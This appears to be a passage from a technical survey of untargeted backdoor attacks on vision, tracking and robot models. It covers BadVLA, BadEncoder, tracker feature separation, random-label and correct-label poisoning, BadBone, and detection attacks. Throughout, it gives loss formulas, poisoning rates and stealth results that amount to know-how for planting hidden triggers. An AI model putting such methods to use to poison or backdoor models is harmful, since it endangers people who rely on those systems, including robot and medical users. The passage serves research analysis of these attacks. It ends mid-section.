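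Larger networks leave even more room for harmless movement. The digit classifier in *BadNets* has 512 features and ten classes. The differences between ten weight vectors span at most nine dimensions, which leaves at least 503 dimensions in which features can move any distance without changing the order of the logits. A separation loss on those 512 features would reward movement in these dimensions as much as movement in any other direction.

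Trackers and robot models have many layers after the point where the attacker measures the distance, so no single inequality describes them, but the requirement is similar. The shift must include a component that the later layers respond to strongly enough to overcome the evidence for the correct output. The clean features must also stay where the later layers can use them, or the model will fail without the trigger too. Neither separation loss measures how the later layers respond to the shift, so the attacker has to test the finished model to find out whether the separation causes errors. Distance is still a useful guide in practice. Li and colleagues found that trackers with larger feature distances did worse on triggered videos.

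### No natural stopping point

The BadVLA objective also has no minimum if features can grow without limit. If the clean features match the reference model's exactly, the reference term is zero and the total is $-\alpha$ times the average squared distance. At a distance of 6 this is $-36\alpha$, and at a distance of 60 it is $-3{,}600\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the total fall more slowly but doesn't stop it, because the reference term applies only to clean images and doesn't penalise moving the triggered features farther.

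The same weights process clean and triggered images, which limits how far training can separate their features. A change that moves the triggered features usually disturbs the clean ones too, and the reference term penalises that. Training also ends after a fixed number of steps. In one of Li and colleagues' trackers, the feature loss rose from 0.58 after the first pass through the data to 8.47 after the thirtieth, and was still 8.46 after the fiftieth. It may have levelled off because the weights had almost stopped changing, not because it had reached a ceiling. The learning rate was shrinking exponentially and had dropped below 2% of its initial value by the thirtieth pass.

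### The choice of distance

The two distances also push the features apart differently. With the L1 distance, every coordinate in which the features differ gets an equally strong push, regardless of the size of the difference. With the squared distance, the push is proportional to the existing difference, so coordinates that already react to the trigger move most, and the push gets stronger as the gap widens. If a network ignored the trigger completely, the gap would be zero and so would the push from a squared-distance loss. Real networks always react a little to a visible object. *BadVLA* reports a cosine similarity of 0.98, not 1, between clean and triggered features before the attack.

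Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) uses it in an untargeted attack on image encoders, the networks that supply visual features to models that answer questions about pictures. In the notation used so far, the encoder is trained to minimise

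$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\varphi_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, \varphi_\theta(x))\big] \;+\; \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\varphi_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),\, \varphi_\theta(\tilde{x}_j))\big] \;-\; \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\varphi_\theta(x),\, \varphi_{\text{ref}}(x))\big]$$

The left-hand and right-hand terms are averaged over images, and the middle term over pairs of different images. The left-hand term turns each triggered feature away from its clean counterpart. The middle term keeps the triggered features from all pointing in the same direction, which could happen under the losses used by Li and colleagues and by *BadVLA*. The right-hand term keeps clean features aligned with those of the original encoder.

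Every part of this objective is bounded, so training can't lower it forever. It also avoids the failure in the toy example. The point (10, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1 with (4, 0), so moving there doesn't lower the objective. Moving to (−2, 0) does, because its similarity is −1, the lowest possible value.

Turning the features still doesn't guarantee an error. A clean feature 50 degrees to one side of $w_1$ could end up 50 degrees to the other side, where its similarity to the original is −0.17 but it still belongs to class 1. In this toy classifier, only a similarity of −0.5 or lower guarantees a wrong answer, because two directions inside the same wedge are always less than 120 degrees apart. A real network has no such threshold, because its class regions have irregular shapes and biases make the length of a feature matter too.

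### The choice of layer

A gap between features in one layer may not carry over to the next. Many networks contain normalisation layers that rescale vectors to a standard length. If such a layer came after the features in the toy example, it would turn both (4, 0) and (10, 0) into (1, 0), removing all 6 units of separation.

A network can also rely on layers other than the one the attacker chose. One of the trackers that Li and colleagues attacked uses features from several layers of the extractor. It might have relied on the other layers if the attack had separated the features in only one, so Li and colleagues averaged the feature loss over all the layers it uses.

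Some triggers are harder to separate than others. An, Luo and colleagues (*FlowHijack*, 2026) adapted BadVLA's method to π0, a robot model that generates smooth continuous movements, to compare it with their own attack. In one test suite, the robot failed every task when the trigger was a white patch, but only 11.2% of them when it was an upside-down cup. That is not much above the 5.6% it failed with no trigger.

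An and colleagues suspect that the attack conflicts with the encoder's earlier training. An encoder that generalises well computes similar features for an upright cup and an upside-down one, because the difference rarely matters. The separation term pushes these features apart, while the reference term keeps the features of ordinary scenes, including those with upright cups, in place. They conclude that this conflict makes the optimisation intractable. That seems too strong, because the same kind of trigger caused 68.9% of tasks to fail in another suite, where the robot completed 96.7% without the trigger. They also didn't measure the feature distances, so the conflict remains a hypothesis.

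### Are triggered features orthogonal to clean ones?

*BadVLA* states that its first-stage loss maps triggered inputs to an "orthogonal subspace", meaning a set of directions at right angles to the clean features. This does not follow from the loss. For a clean feature $a$ and a triggered feature $b$ with an angle $\gamma$ between them,

$$\lVert b - a \rVert_2^2 = \lVert a \rVert_2^2 + \lVert b \rVert_2^2 - 2\,\lVert a \rVert_2\, \lVert b \rVert_2 \cos\gamma$$

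If the lengths are fixed, the distance between the vectors is greatest when they point in opposite directions, not when they are at right angles. If the length of $b$ can grow, the distance can increase without limit at any angle. In the toy example, one of the two moves leaves the angle at 0 degrees and the other changes it to 180 degrees, and the separation term rewards both equally.

The measurements in *BadVLA* show a large change of direction, but not orthogonality. After the first stage, the cosine similarity between clean and triggered features, averaged over pairs of images, fell from 0.98 to 0.21, or an angle of about 78 degrees. This average also can't show that the triggered features occupy a separate subspace, because that would require every triggered feature to be at right angles to every clean one.

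If the trigger simply added a large component unrelated to the scene, we would expect a low similarity. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, so this would happen even if the loss did not favour right angles. Adding a shift perpendicular to a clean feature and about 4.7 times as long would produce a similarity of 0.21.

### Pulling towards a target instead

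Targeted attacks in feature space replace the push with a pull. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, plant a backdoor in an image encoder that other people will later use to build classifiers. The attacker chooses a target class, such as "truck", and finds an example image $x_t$ of it. With cosine similarity as the measure, the encoder learns to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\varphi_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, \varphi_\theta(x_t))\big] \;-\; \lambda_1 \cos(\varphi_\theta(x_t),\, \varphi_{\text{ref}}(x_t)) \;-\; \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\varphi_\theta(x),\, \varphi_{\text{ref}}(x))\big]$$

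The left-hand term pulls every triggered image towards the example. The middle term keeps the example in place, since otherwise it and the triggered images could meet somewhere that no classifier would recognise as a truck. The right-hand term is a reference term for clean images, like the one in *BadVLA*. The data-only attack by Feng and colleagues also works by pulling, using relabelled samples to shift the victim's decision boundary so that it includes triggered images.

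Pulling triggered features toward an example has an end point, because the loss can't improve once they line up with it. Pulling also specifies where the features should go, which pushing does not. But the answer that location produces still depends on the later layers. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks as the example. The share of triggered images classified as trucks was 99.7% with one photograph, 11.6% with another and 0.2% with the third. They note that the attack works if the finished classifier puts the example in the target class, and the attacker doesn't train that classifier.

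The feature training may have worked even for the photograph with the 0.2% result. If the triggered images did gather around that photograph in feature space, and the classifier misclassified it, nearly all of them would have received the same label as the photograph. The targeted attack would have failed, but by the untargeted measure it would have succeeded on every image whose true class differed from that label.

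## What has feature separation done in experiments?

Researchers have tested feature-separation losses mostly on object trackers and robot models. The losses produced working backdoors in both, but the strength of the effect varied a lot with the model, the trigger and the research group measuring it.

### Three object trackers

Li and colleagues published the first demonstration in their 2022 tracking paper. They attacked SiamFC, an early and simple tracker, and the newer SiamRPN++ and SiamFC++. The trigger was a black-and-white square covering 1% of the search area, and they added it to 10% of the training samples. For comparison, they also trained each tracker with the same settings once with no attack and once with flipped labels.

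The main test set was OTB100, which has 100 videos of about 100 to 4,000 frames each. The AUC score in the table is roughly the average overlap between the predicted box and the true one, so 100 would mean a perfect match in every frame.

| Tracker | Training | No trigger | Trigger in first frame only | Trigger in first 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | No attack | 58.93 | 54.06 | 54.44 |
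| SiamFC | Label flipping | 53.78 | 9.51 | 7.64 |
| SiamFC | Feature separation | 57.82 | 10.20 | 6.49 |
| SiamRPN++ | No attack | 63.18 | 61.64 | 62.15 |
| SiamRPN++ | Label flipping | 54.85 | 21.02 | 15.84 |
| SiamRPN++ | Feature separation | 55.72 | 12.75 | 6.79 |
| SiamFC++ | No attack | 64.13 | 59.79 | 61.51 |
| SiamFC++ | Label flipping | 60.81 | 57.79 | 57.04 |
| SiamFC++ | Feature separation | 62.73 | 18.78 | 10.65 |

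The two attacks differed most clearly on the SiamFC++ tracker. After feature separation, a square in the first frame cut the score from 62.73 to 18.78, and a square in the first 10% of frames cut it to 10.65. After label flipping, the score stayed near 57 in both conditions. With the square in the first frame, the label-flipped tracker lost 3.02 points, less than the 4.34 points that the unattacked tracker lost, so label flipping effectively planted no backdoor.

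A single frame can do so much damage because these trackers keep the first-frame template for the rest of the video. Errors also tend to lead to more errors, because the tracker searches near the last predicted box and one badly placed box can put that search in the wrong part of the next frame.

The attack had a similar effect on two other sets of videos, though one triggered frame was not always enough to ruin the tracking. On GOT10K, where Li and colleagues used 180 short videos, the score of the separated SiamFC++ fell from 70.54 to 35.82 with the trigger in the first frame and to 13.32 with it in the first 10% of frames. On LaSOT, whose 280 test videos average about 2,500 frames, the score fell from 49.25 to 16.39 and 5.56 under the same two conditions. The attack also worked when SiamFC++ was trained on four datasets instead of two, with its score on OTB100 falling from 64.91 to 23.19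 after one triggered frame.

Li and colleagues also described what the attacked SiamFC++ does when the trigger appears in the first frame. Sometimes it follows a different object, and sometimes it stays near the right one but draws a box that is much too large or too small. In some videos it loses the object and later finds it again, probably because the object happens to move back into the misplaced box. In others, the attack fails and the box looks normal. They showed an example of each outcome but didn't report how often each occurred, so it is unclear which is typical.

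### Why label flipping worked on one tracker

On SiamFC, label flipping worked about as well as feature separation. With the trigger in the first frame, label flipping reduced the score to 9.51 and feature separation reduced it to 10.20. This exception supports the idea behind the separation loss, because SiamFC is also the tracker in which label flipping separated the features. As training reduced the loss on the flipped labels, the distance between triggered and clean features grew, even though the objective did not include that distance.

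The flipped labels are used to train SiamFC's only output branch, but just one of the three in SiamFC++. At the end of training, Li and colleagues compared each branch's loss on triggered frames with its loss on clean ones. For the scoring branch of SiamFC++, the gap was 0.02 with no attack, 0.43 after label flipping and 0.75 after feature separation. For the branch that locates the box, the corresponding gaps were 0.05, 0.03 and 0.54. Label flipping had made the tracker score triggered boxes wrongly without affecting how it located them.

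SiamRPN++ fits the pattern less well. Li and colleagues report that label flipping left its triggered and clean features very close together, yet one triggered frame still cut its score from 54.85 to 21.02. Feature separation cut the score further, to 12.75, but a tracker evidently doesn't need widely separated features to fail badly. They also say that separation correlates well with the success of label flipping across the three trackers, but the correlation is at most suggestive with so few trackers, one of them a partial exception.

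A test on SiamFC alone gives better evidence. Li and colleagues varied the share of training samples used for the separation steps, which changed how far the features moved. In the table below, precision measures how well the tracker locates the centre of the object.

| Share of samples used | Feature distance | Precision, no trigger | Precision, trigger in first frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39 | 79.23 | 72.43 |
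| 2% | 0.51 | 79.31 | 63.83 |
| 4% | 1.04 | 78.95 | 31.31 |
| 6% | 1.69 | 75.77 | 19.21 |
| 8% | 4.27 | 77.68 | 12.54 |
| 10% | 8.46 | 75.98 | 11.06 |

Precision on triggered videos had fallen by 53 points by the time the distance reached 1.69, and the next fivefold increase in distance lowered it by only another 8. Once the features have moved far enough to break the match between template and search region, moving them farther adds little. The attacker could have stopped at 4% or 6% and still had a fairly effective backdoor.

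### Clean performance and a printed trigger

The attack lowered SiamFC++'s AUC on clean videos by only 1.4 to 2.2 points across the three test sets. SiamRPN++'s clean score fell much more, by 7.5 points on OTB100, 10.4 on LaSOT and 13.2 on GOT10K. A user who knew how SiamRPN++ performs without the backdoor would probably notice a loss that large, so on this tracker the attack was effective but not very well hidden.

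Label flipping lowered the clean scores of SiamRPN++ even more than feature separation did, by 15.0 points on GOT10K and 14.6 on LaSOT, so feature separation itself may not be the cause of the loss. The tracker seems to handle both kinds of interference poorly, and Li and colleagues don't explain why.

They also tested the attack in the physical world by printing the square, sticking it on an iPad and on a person, and filming each with a smartphone. The backdoored SiamFC++ drew boxes that were much too small in both videos, and by the end of the iPad video it was following the wrong object. So the trigger can survive printing and filming, but we can't tell how often from two videos without any scores.

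### BadVLA on simulated robots

Three years later, *BadVLA* brought feature separation to robot models. Its main experiments attacked OpenVLA on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out written instructions. It used four suites of tasks, which vary the layout of the scene, the objects, the goal or the length of the task. The three triggers were a block of pixels added to the image, a red mug and a red stick.

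| Trigger | Clean tasks completed, by suite | Tasks completed with the trigger | Average composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 95.0% to 96.7% | 0% in all four suites | 98.3 |
| Red mug | 95.0% to 100% | 5.0% in one suite, 0% in three | 97.8 |
| Red stick | 93.3% to 100% | 5.0% in one suite, 0% in three | 96.1 |

The unmodified models completed at least 93.3% of tasks in every suite with a trigger in view, so the triggers alone did not seriously hinder them. Without a trigger, the backdoored models' success rates were at most 5 percentage points lower than the unmodified models' in any suite. Smaller pixel blocks were somewhat less effective, but moving the block elsewhere in the image made little difference.

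In the paths plotted in BadVLA, the arm starts normally, drifts away from the intended route and then misses the object. The attack does not make the arm jump to a fixed wrong movement. Small errors add up over a long task, as they do in tracking, so feature separation doesn't have to make any single movement very wrong.

After the attack, the second model, SpatialVLA, completed 70% of tasks without the trigger in each of three simulated tests, and none with it. The unmodified model had also completed 70% in two of the tests, and 80% in the third, which involved picking up a drinks can.

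### Reading the composite score

The composite score multiplies the effect of the trigger by the share of clean performance that remains, so a single figure can be hard to interpret. On the drinks-can task, the robot failed every triggered run, but the attack scored only 87.5 because clean success fell from 80% to 70%.

In the score, a gain on clean tasks can also offset failures of the attack. In one suite, the robot with the mug backdoor still completed 5.0% of triggered tasks, which on its own would give a score of 94.7. But the backdoored model happened to complete 100% of clean tasks, against 98.3% for the unmodified one, which raised the score to 96.4. Completing more clean tasks does not make the attack stronger, so the two success rates are more informative than their product.

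The number of test runs also limits how precise the success rates are. Every rate in the OpenVLA comparison is a multiple of one sixtieth, which is consistent with 60 runs for each combination of suite and trigger. If so, a difference of 1.7 percentage points is a single run, and zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%. The SpatialVLA rates are all multiples of 10%. If each comes from ten runs, zero successes is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

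### Removing one part at a time

The most direct evidence about the separation term comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. The averages below cover the four LIBERO suites.

| Version | Clean tasks completed | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 96.7% | – |
| Full attack | 95.9% | 98.8 |
| Without the separation term | 92.1% | 1.2 |
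| Without the reference term | 74.2% | 76.5 |
| Without the second stage | 0% | 0.0 |

(The full attack scores 98.8 here and 98.3 in the main results because the ablation compares it with a slightly lower baseline for the long tasks, 95.0% instead of 96.7%.)

Without the separation term, the average score fell from 98.8 to 1.2. This shows that the term caused the failures, rather than the two-stage retraining. Together with the fall in cosine similarity between clean and triggered features from 0.98 to 0.21, this is good evidence that moving the features disables the robot. It doesn't show that feature separation is better than other ways of planting a backdoor, because without the term nothing in the training rewards a response to the trigger, and a model with no backdoor would be expected to score near zero.

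Without the reference term, the score fell to 76.5, but the results for the individual suites suggest that the trigger was as effective as before and the whole loss was in clean performance. On the long tasks, for example, clean success was 38.3%, compared with 95.0% for the unmodified model. The ratio is 40.3%, which is exactly the reported score for those tasks, so the robot must have failed practically every triggered run. The same calculation works for the other three suites.

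The damage also differed between suites. Without the reference term, the model completed 93.3% of clean tasks in the suite that varies the objects, but only 38.3% in the suite of long tasks. A slightly damaged model has more opportunities to fail during a long task, which may be why the damage was greatest there.

### The comparison attacks had already failed

The two comparison attacks in *BadVLA* left the robot unable to complete any task even without the trigger, in all twelve combinations of suite and trigger. One paired triggered images with random movements. The other changed the loss to push the movements on triggered images as far as possible from the correct ones.

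This makes the comparison weak, because a backdoor's effect can't be measured in a robot that always fails, and a result of zero everywhere may come from badly chosen settings rather than a limit of the method. *BadVLA* concludes that conventional poisoning is ineffective or inapplicable for such models, but later experiments contradict this. In *AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on robot models, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted targeted backdoors in OpenVLA by poisoning only 4% of the demonstrations. With a text trigger, the robot carried out the attacker's chosen sequence of movements in 86.4% of triggered runs, and it still completed 92.4% of clean tasks.

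That attack teaches the robot one coherent sequence, which is probably easier to learn than random movements, so it isn't a direct replacement for the failed baselines. But it shows that a robot model of this kind can learn from poisoned demonstrations without losing its ordinary skills. A fair test would compare feature separation with a poisoning attack that had been tuned until it worked.

### Retests by other groups

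*AttackVLA*, a benchmark, also reran BadVLA on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast. The robots failed an average of 98.8% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model, when the trigger was a patch of pixels, and 98.1% to 98.7% when it was a red mug. These figures are close to the original ones and include a model that the original experiments didn't cover.

Li, Zhao and colleagues warn that a robot may fail a triggered task because of the attack or because it was never good at the task. The warning matters most for SpatialVLA. One version with a different backdoor completed only 14.3% of the long tasks without a trigger, so a 100% failure rate on those tasks would be weak evidence of the trigger's effect. However, they report that the BadVLA models kept standard performance on clean inputs.

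All of these robots were simulated. The benchmark also tested three other attacks on a physical arm, using π0-fast. One of them, TabVLA, makes the robot open its gripper when it sees the trigger. The attack succeeded in 94.0% of simulated runs with a visual trigger but only 20.0% of runs on the real arm. The benchmark's own targeted backdoor did about as well on the arm (50.0%) as in simulation (48.2%). BadVLA's results in simulation therefore may not predict how it would perform on a real robot.

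*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect in a larger retest of BadVLA. It tested the attack on four robot models, with 500 triggered runs for each combination of model and suite. The right-hand column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the share of successful runs that the backdoor eliminated. This share is the first factor in BadVLA's own composite score.

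| Model | Failures with trigger, no backdoor | Failures with trigger, BadVLA | Successes eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 32.3% | 91.2% | 87% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.8% | 75.9% | 74% |
| π0 | 8.7% | 72.4% | 70% |
| π0.5 | 5.9% | 66.7% | 65% |

On π0.5, a third of triggered runs still succeeded. The backdoor is still serious, but its effect is well short of the near-total failure in the other two sets of experiments. Huang and colleagues also don't give BadVLA's success rate without the trigger, so some of these failures may have nothing to do with the trigger.

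Part of the gap may come from the model version. The robots in *BadVLA* completed 96.7% of long tasks before the attack. Huang and colleagues list 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version, and 53.7% for the original OpenVLA. If *BadVLA* used a model like OpenVLA-OFT, the comparable result is 75.9%, not 91.2%.

BadVLA's effect also depends on the trigger. In the π0 experiments by An and colleagues, it caused complete failure with a white patch but had almost no effect with an upside-down cup. Results may also differ between papers because Huang and colleagues and An and colleagues each ran BadVLA as a rival to their own attack, which gave them less reason to search for the settings that suited it best. Li, Zhao and colleagues also presented their own attack, but it was targeted and did not compete with BadVLA on failure rates.

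Huang and colleagues compared BadVLA with targeted attacks on the same measure. One of them, GoBA, teaches the robot to handle an object of the attacker's choice instead of the one in the instruction. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, GoBA caused failures in 94.2% of triggered runs on OpenVLA and 73.9% on π0.5, slightly more than BadVLA on both. Huang and colleagues' own targeted attack caused failures in 98.8% and 89.1%, respectively.

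A targeted attack can make a model fail its assigned tasks even when it doesn't achieve the attacker's goal. In one suite, GoBA made OpenVLA-OFT fail 94.2% of its assigned tasks but complete the attacker's task only 35.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that task failure is a poor measure of control. High failure rates also give an attacker no particular reason to prefer feature separation. Its main advantage may be that it does little harm to clean performance, whereas GoBA reduced OpenVLA-OFT's clean success from 97.1% to 81.5%. However, there are no clean results for BadVLA from the same experiment, so this comparison is across papers.

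### Variations on the robot attack

BadVLA's two stages change many weights. *FlipVLA* (2026) studies a much more restricted attack, which plants a backdoor only by flipping bits in a robot model's stored weights. On OpenVLA-OFT, a version of BadVLA adapted to this setting succeeded 7.13% of the time, compared with 90.22% for FlipVLA's own method. The original BadVLA attacker has far more freedom to change weights, so this is not a failed replication, but it does suggest that the separation objective needs that freedom.

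Results also conflict on how well the backdoor survives further training. *BadVLA* reports high scores after training on new tasks, but *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports that the BadVLA attack's average success rate after users fine-tuned the model was 31.7% on OpenVLA and 45.2% on π0.5.

*ATAAT* (2026) describes a way to separate features in OpenVLA by designing the poisoned samples, without interfering in the training. The attacker therefore cannot keep increasing the distance between features in the victim's network, as they could with a separation loss. The attack is also targeted at a chosen action, so its success rates measure something different from BadVLA's.

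### Video segmentation and medical images

An experiment on another video task supports part of the tracking paper's diagnosis. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked SAM2 and similar models, which trace an object's exact shape through a video after a user marks it with a point, a box or a rough outline. Ordinary poisoning, with a trigger on some frames and false outlines as labels, succeeded at most about 5% of the time.

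To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at the gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights. Clean and triggered frames produced largely aligned gradients in the image encoder, so training did little to make the encoder treat them differently. The model's attention also stayed on the object the user had marked. This resembles label flipping on SiamFC++, where the false labels changed one output but not the features that all the outputs share.

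The attack first trains the encoder to separate triggered frames, then trains the later part of the model to respond to them. With 5% of the data poisoned, one version succeeded 95.3% of the time on a standard set of videos when users marked the object with a point. This shows that changing the features can make an attack work when false labels alone fail. But the attack pulls all triggered frames towards a chosen point in feature space and teaches the model to produce a chosen outline there, usually an empty one, so it is not evidence that pushing features away without a destination would have been enough.

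Neither the tracking study nor BadVLA measured how a classifier's errors spread over its classes. Nearly any large disturbance makes a tracker or a robot fail, but this is not true of a classifier. Good results on trackers and robots therefore don't guarantee a high error rate on a ten-class image classifier, let alone errors spread over many classes.

*Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this case. The paper studies MedCLIP, which matches chest X-rays with written descriptions and can use the best match as a diagnosis. The attacker downloads the model, trains it further and uploads the altered version for others to use. During this training, the attacker pairs a few triggered images with the wrong descriptions and adds a distance term. This term keeps the features of clean images in place and pushes those of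 triggered images away, much as BadVLA did a year later.

With both parts together, mismatching only 0.05% of the data gave a 99% success rate, and the model remained accurate on clean images. Because the attack used false labels as well as the distance term, this result doesn't show what the distance term could achieve alone. Jin and colleagues also consider untargeted attacks, which they judge by how far accuracy falls on triggered images. This measure counts wrong diagnoses but doesn't show whether the model gives many different ones or always the same one.

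## How else can an untargeted backdoor be trained?

Attackers train most untargeted backdoors in image classifiers by altering the training data or changing the loss on the model's output, rather than by using a feature-separation loss. These methods directly reward wrong answers, whereas feature separation rewards a shift in the model's features that may not cause a wrong answer.

### Random labels

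The simplest method is a data-only attack from the watermark paper by Li and colleagues. They add a trigger to a random selection of training images and replace each image's label with a new one, $y'$, drawn with equal probability from all $K$ classes. The victim then trains on the altered and untouched images together, using the ordinary loss.

The cross-entropy loss explains why it works. If triggered images carry every label equally often, and the network can't predict which label a given image has, the average loss on a triggered image is

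$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. This is smallest when every $p_k$ equals $1/K$. Small differences between images then decide which class has the highest logit. The true class should still win about once in $K$ times, so with ten classes we would expect the 90% success rate of random guessing.

Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the network misclassified 92.30% of triggered images. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.59%, compared with 92.53% for an unpoisoned network. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, the attack's success rate was 82.00%. Random guessing among 50 classes would have given 98%, so the network must still have been recognising some of the triggered images.

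The 92.30% figure is at the high end of what the method achieves. In the same paper, resizing the trigger gave rates of 82.6% to 88.3%, and faintly warping the whole image gave 73.0%. In *Domain Watermark*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with a different network and got an average of 84.52% over five runs.

### Correct labels and altered images

Someone who inspects the training data may notice a cat labelled "truck". Li and colleagues therefore designed a second version that keeps every label correct and alters only the pixels. It consists of two nested optimisations:

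$$\max_{G}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_s}\Big[L\big(f_{\theta^{*}}(G(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda H\big(f_{\theta^{*}}(G(x))\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

In the right-hand part, the victim trains as usual on the poisoned dataset $D_p$. In the left-hand part, the attacker searches for an image alteration $G$, applied to a selected subset $D_s$, that makes the trained network fail. The attacker raises both the loss on the true class and the entropy $H$ of the predicted probabilities, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. $H$ is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

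The two terms conflict somewhat. At maximum entropy the true class is as likely as any other, which limits the success rate to $(K-1)/K$. To succeed every time, the attack has to make the true class less likely than at least one other class, so the probabilities can't all be equal.

Solving this exactly would mean retraining the network after every small change to the images. Li and colleagues approximate it by making faint changes to the training images, chosen so that learning from them also pushes the network towards errors on images with a visible trigger. The visible trigger itself never appears in the training data. (The matching formula in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign, which would make triggered images easier to classify. This is presumably a misprint, since the attack works.)

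On CIFAR-10, the correct-label version succeeded 89.80% of the time, but clean accuracy fell 5.5 points to 86.99%. For these results, Li and colleagues computed the alterations using triggered images from a single class. When they used all the classes, the success rate dropped to 58.83% on CIFAR-10, and from 74.00% to 42.03% on the ImageNet subset. They suspect that the combined training signal from many classes is too noisy to imitate. They also report that results vary considerably between runs.

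The attacker also has to guess the victim's architecture. Images prepared for ResNet-18 still worked on three other networks, but with success rates of 74% to 79%, at least 8 percentage points lower than on ResNet-18.

Li and colleagues compared this version with two targeted attacks that also keep labels correct. On the ImageNet subset, the untargeted attack succeeded 74% of the time, while the targeted attacks succeeded 30% and 6% of the time. Among images the networks got right without the trigger, the untargeted attack succeeded 60% of the time and each targeted attack less than 3%.

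### Flipped labels in BadBone

In BadBone, Yang and colleagues use false labels to attack visual prompt learning. A user of this method downloads a trained image model, keeps its weights fixed and trains a frame of pixels, called the prompt, which goes around each image so that the model can do a new task. The attacker supplies the model and has data similar to the user's, but can't influence the user's prompt.

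The attacker first learns a prompt, as the user would later do. The attacker then holds that prompt fixed and trains the model to minimise

$$\gamma L_{\text{trig}}+\beta L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha L_{\text{pre}}$$

before repeating both steps. All three terms are cross-entropy losses. $L_{\text{trig}}$ covers triggered images with false labels, $L_{\text{clean}}$ covers clean images from the user's task, and $L_{\text{pre}}$ covers clean images from the model's original task.

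Yang and colleagues tried two rules for the false labels. Random flipping picks any wrong class, and next-class flipping is an all-to-all mapping.

The main experiments used next-class flipping. Across three models and three tasks, the backdoored models misclassified 92.4% to 97.8% of triggered images. Clean models also misclassified 23.7% to 50.9% of them, largely because prompts alone did not adapt those models well to the new tasks. The attacker's extra training improved accuracy on the new task, so a user who tested only that task would think the backdoored model was better. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 51.58% to 91.92%, while its accuracy on the original task fell from 76.15% to 71.81%.

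On ResNet-18, random flipping caused errors on only 65.06% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92.38% for next-class flipping. The trigger clearly had an effect, since the same model misclassified only about 18% of clean images. Random flipping is probably weaker because random labels teach the network only to avoid the true class, while next-class flipping follows a rule it can learn. Next-class flipping also got weaker when the attacker's data came from a different photograph collection. It then caused errors on 74.74% of triggered images, but the model also misclassified 53.42% of clean ones.

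Yang and colleagues report that the trigger has no effect without a prompt. On the original task, the clean and backdoored versions of ResNet-18 both misclassified 30.62% of triggered images. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which the backdoored version misclassified about 34% of *clean* images on that task.

### Making objects disappear

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names its class, so an untargeted backdoor can make it miss objects as well as misclassify them. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, trained detectors to miss objects by altering only the training data. They put a white patch on selected objects and set the width and height of those objects' boxes to zero, which in effect labels the objects as absent. The patch covered 1% of the object's box, and the poisoning rate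 was 5%.

The scores below are mean average precision, from 0 to 100. A detector scores higher for finding objects and placing boxes accurately, and lower for false detections.

| Detector | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 35.2 | 36.9 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 7.7 |
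| TOOD | 41.7 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 13.5 |

The patch hid little, since it lowered the clean models' scores by only 2 to 4 points. The backdoor lowered scores on clean images by at most one point. Luo and colleagues also printed the patch and stuck it on objects such as scissors and a phone. The backdoored Sparse R-CNN missed these objects in the example photographs. They argue that people checking the dataset may overlook the attack, because annotators often forget a few boxes in crowded images.

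### Pushing the output away from the true class

An attacker who controls training can change the output loss instead of the labels. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks With Imperceptible Trigger*, train the classifier together with an autoencoder, a second network that produces a copy of each image with its own faint trigger. An "evasion loss" trains both networks so that the classifier gets the altered copies wrong. With ResNet-18, the attack's success rate was 96.48% on CIFAR-10, 91.27% on German road signs and 90.83% on ImageNet.

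Xue and colleagues intended the wrong answers to be random, but theirs is the earlier attack that, in the test by Wu and Zhang, sent most images of one class to a single wrong class. Wu and Zhang describe the evasion loss as a change to cross-entropy that pushes triggered images away from their true class. (Yinghao Wu is an author of both papers.)

The arithmetic of the simplest loss of this kind shows why the errors could collect in one class. Suppose training tries to make the cross-entropy on the true class $y$ as large as possible. The push on the logit of each wrong class $k$ is then

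$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k}=p_k$$

so the likeliest wrong class gets the strongest push. For the toy stop sign, "speed limit" had a probability of 27% and "warning" had 1%. Training would push the "speed limit" logit up about 20 times as hard, and its lead over "warning" would keep growing.

### How CUBA spreads the probabilities

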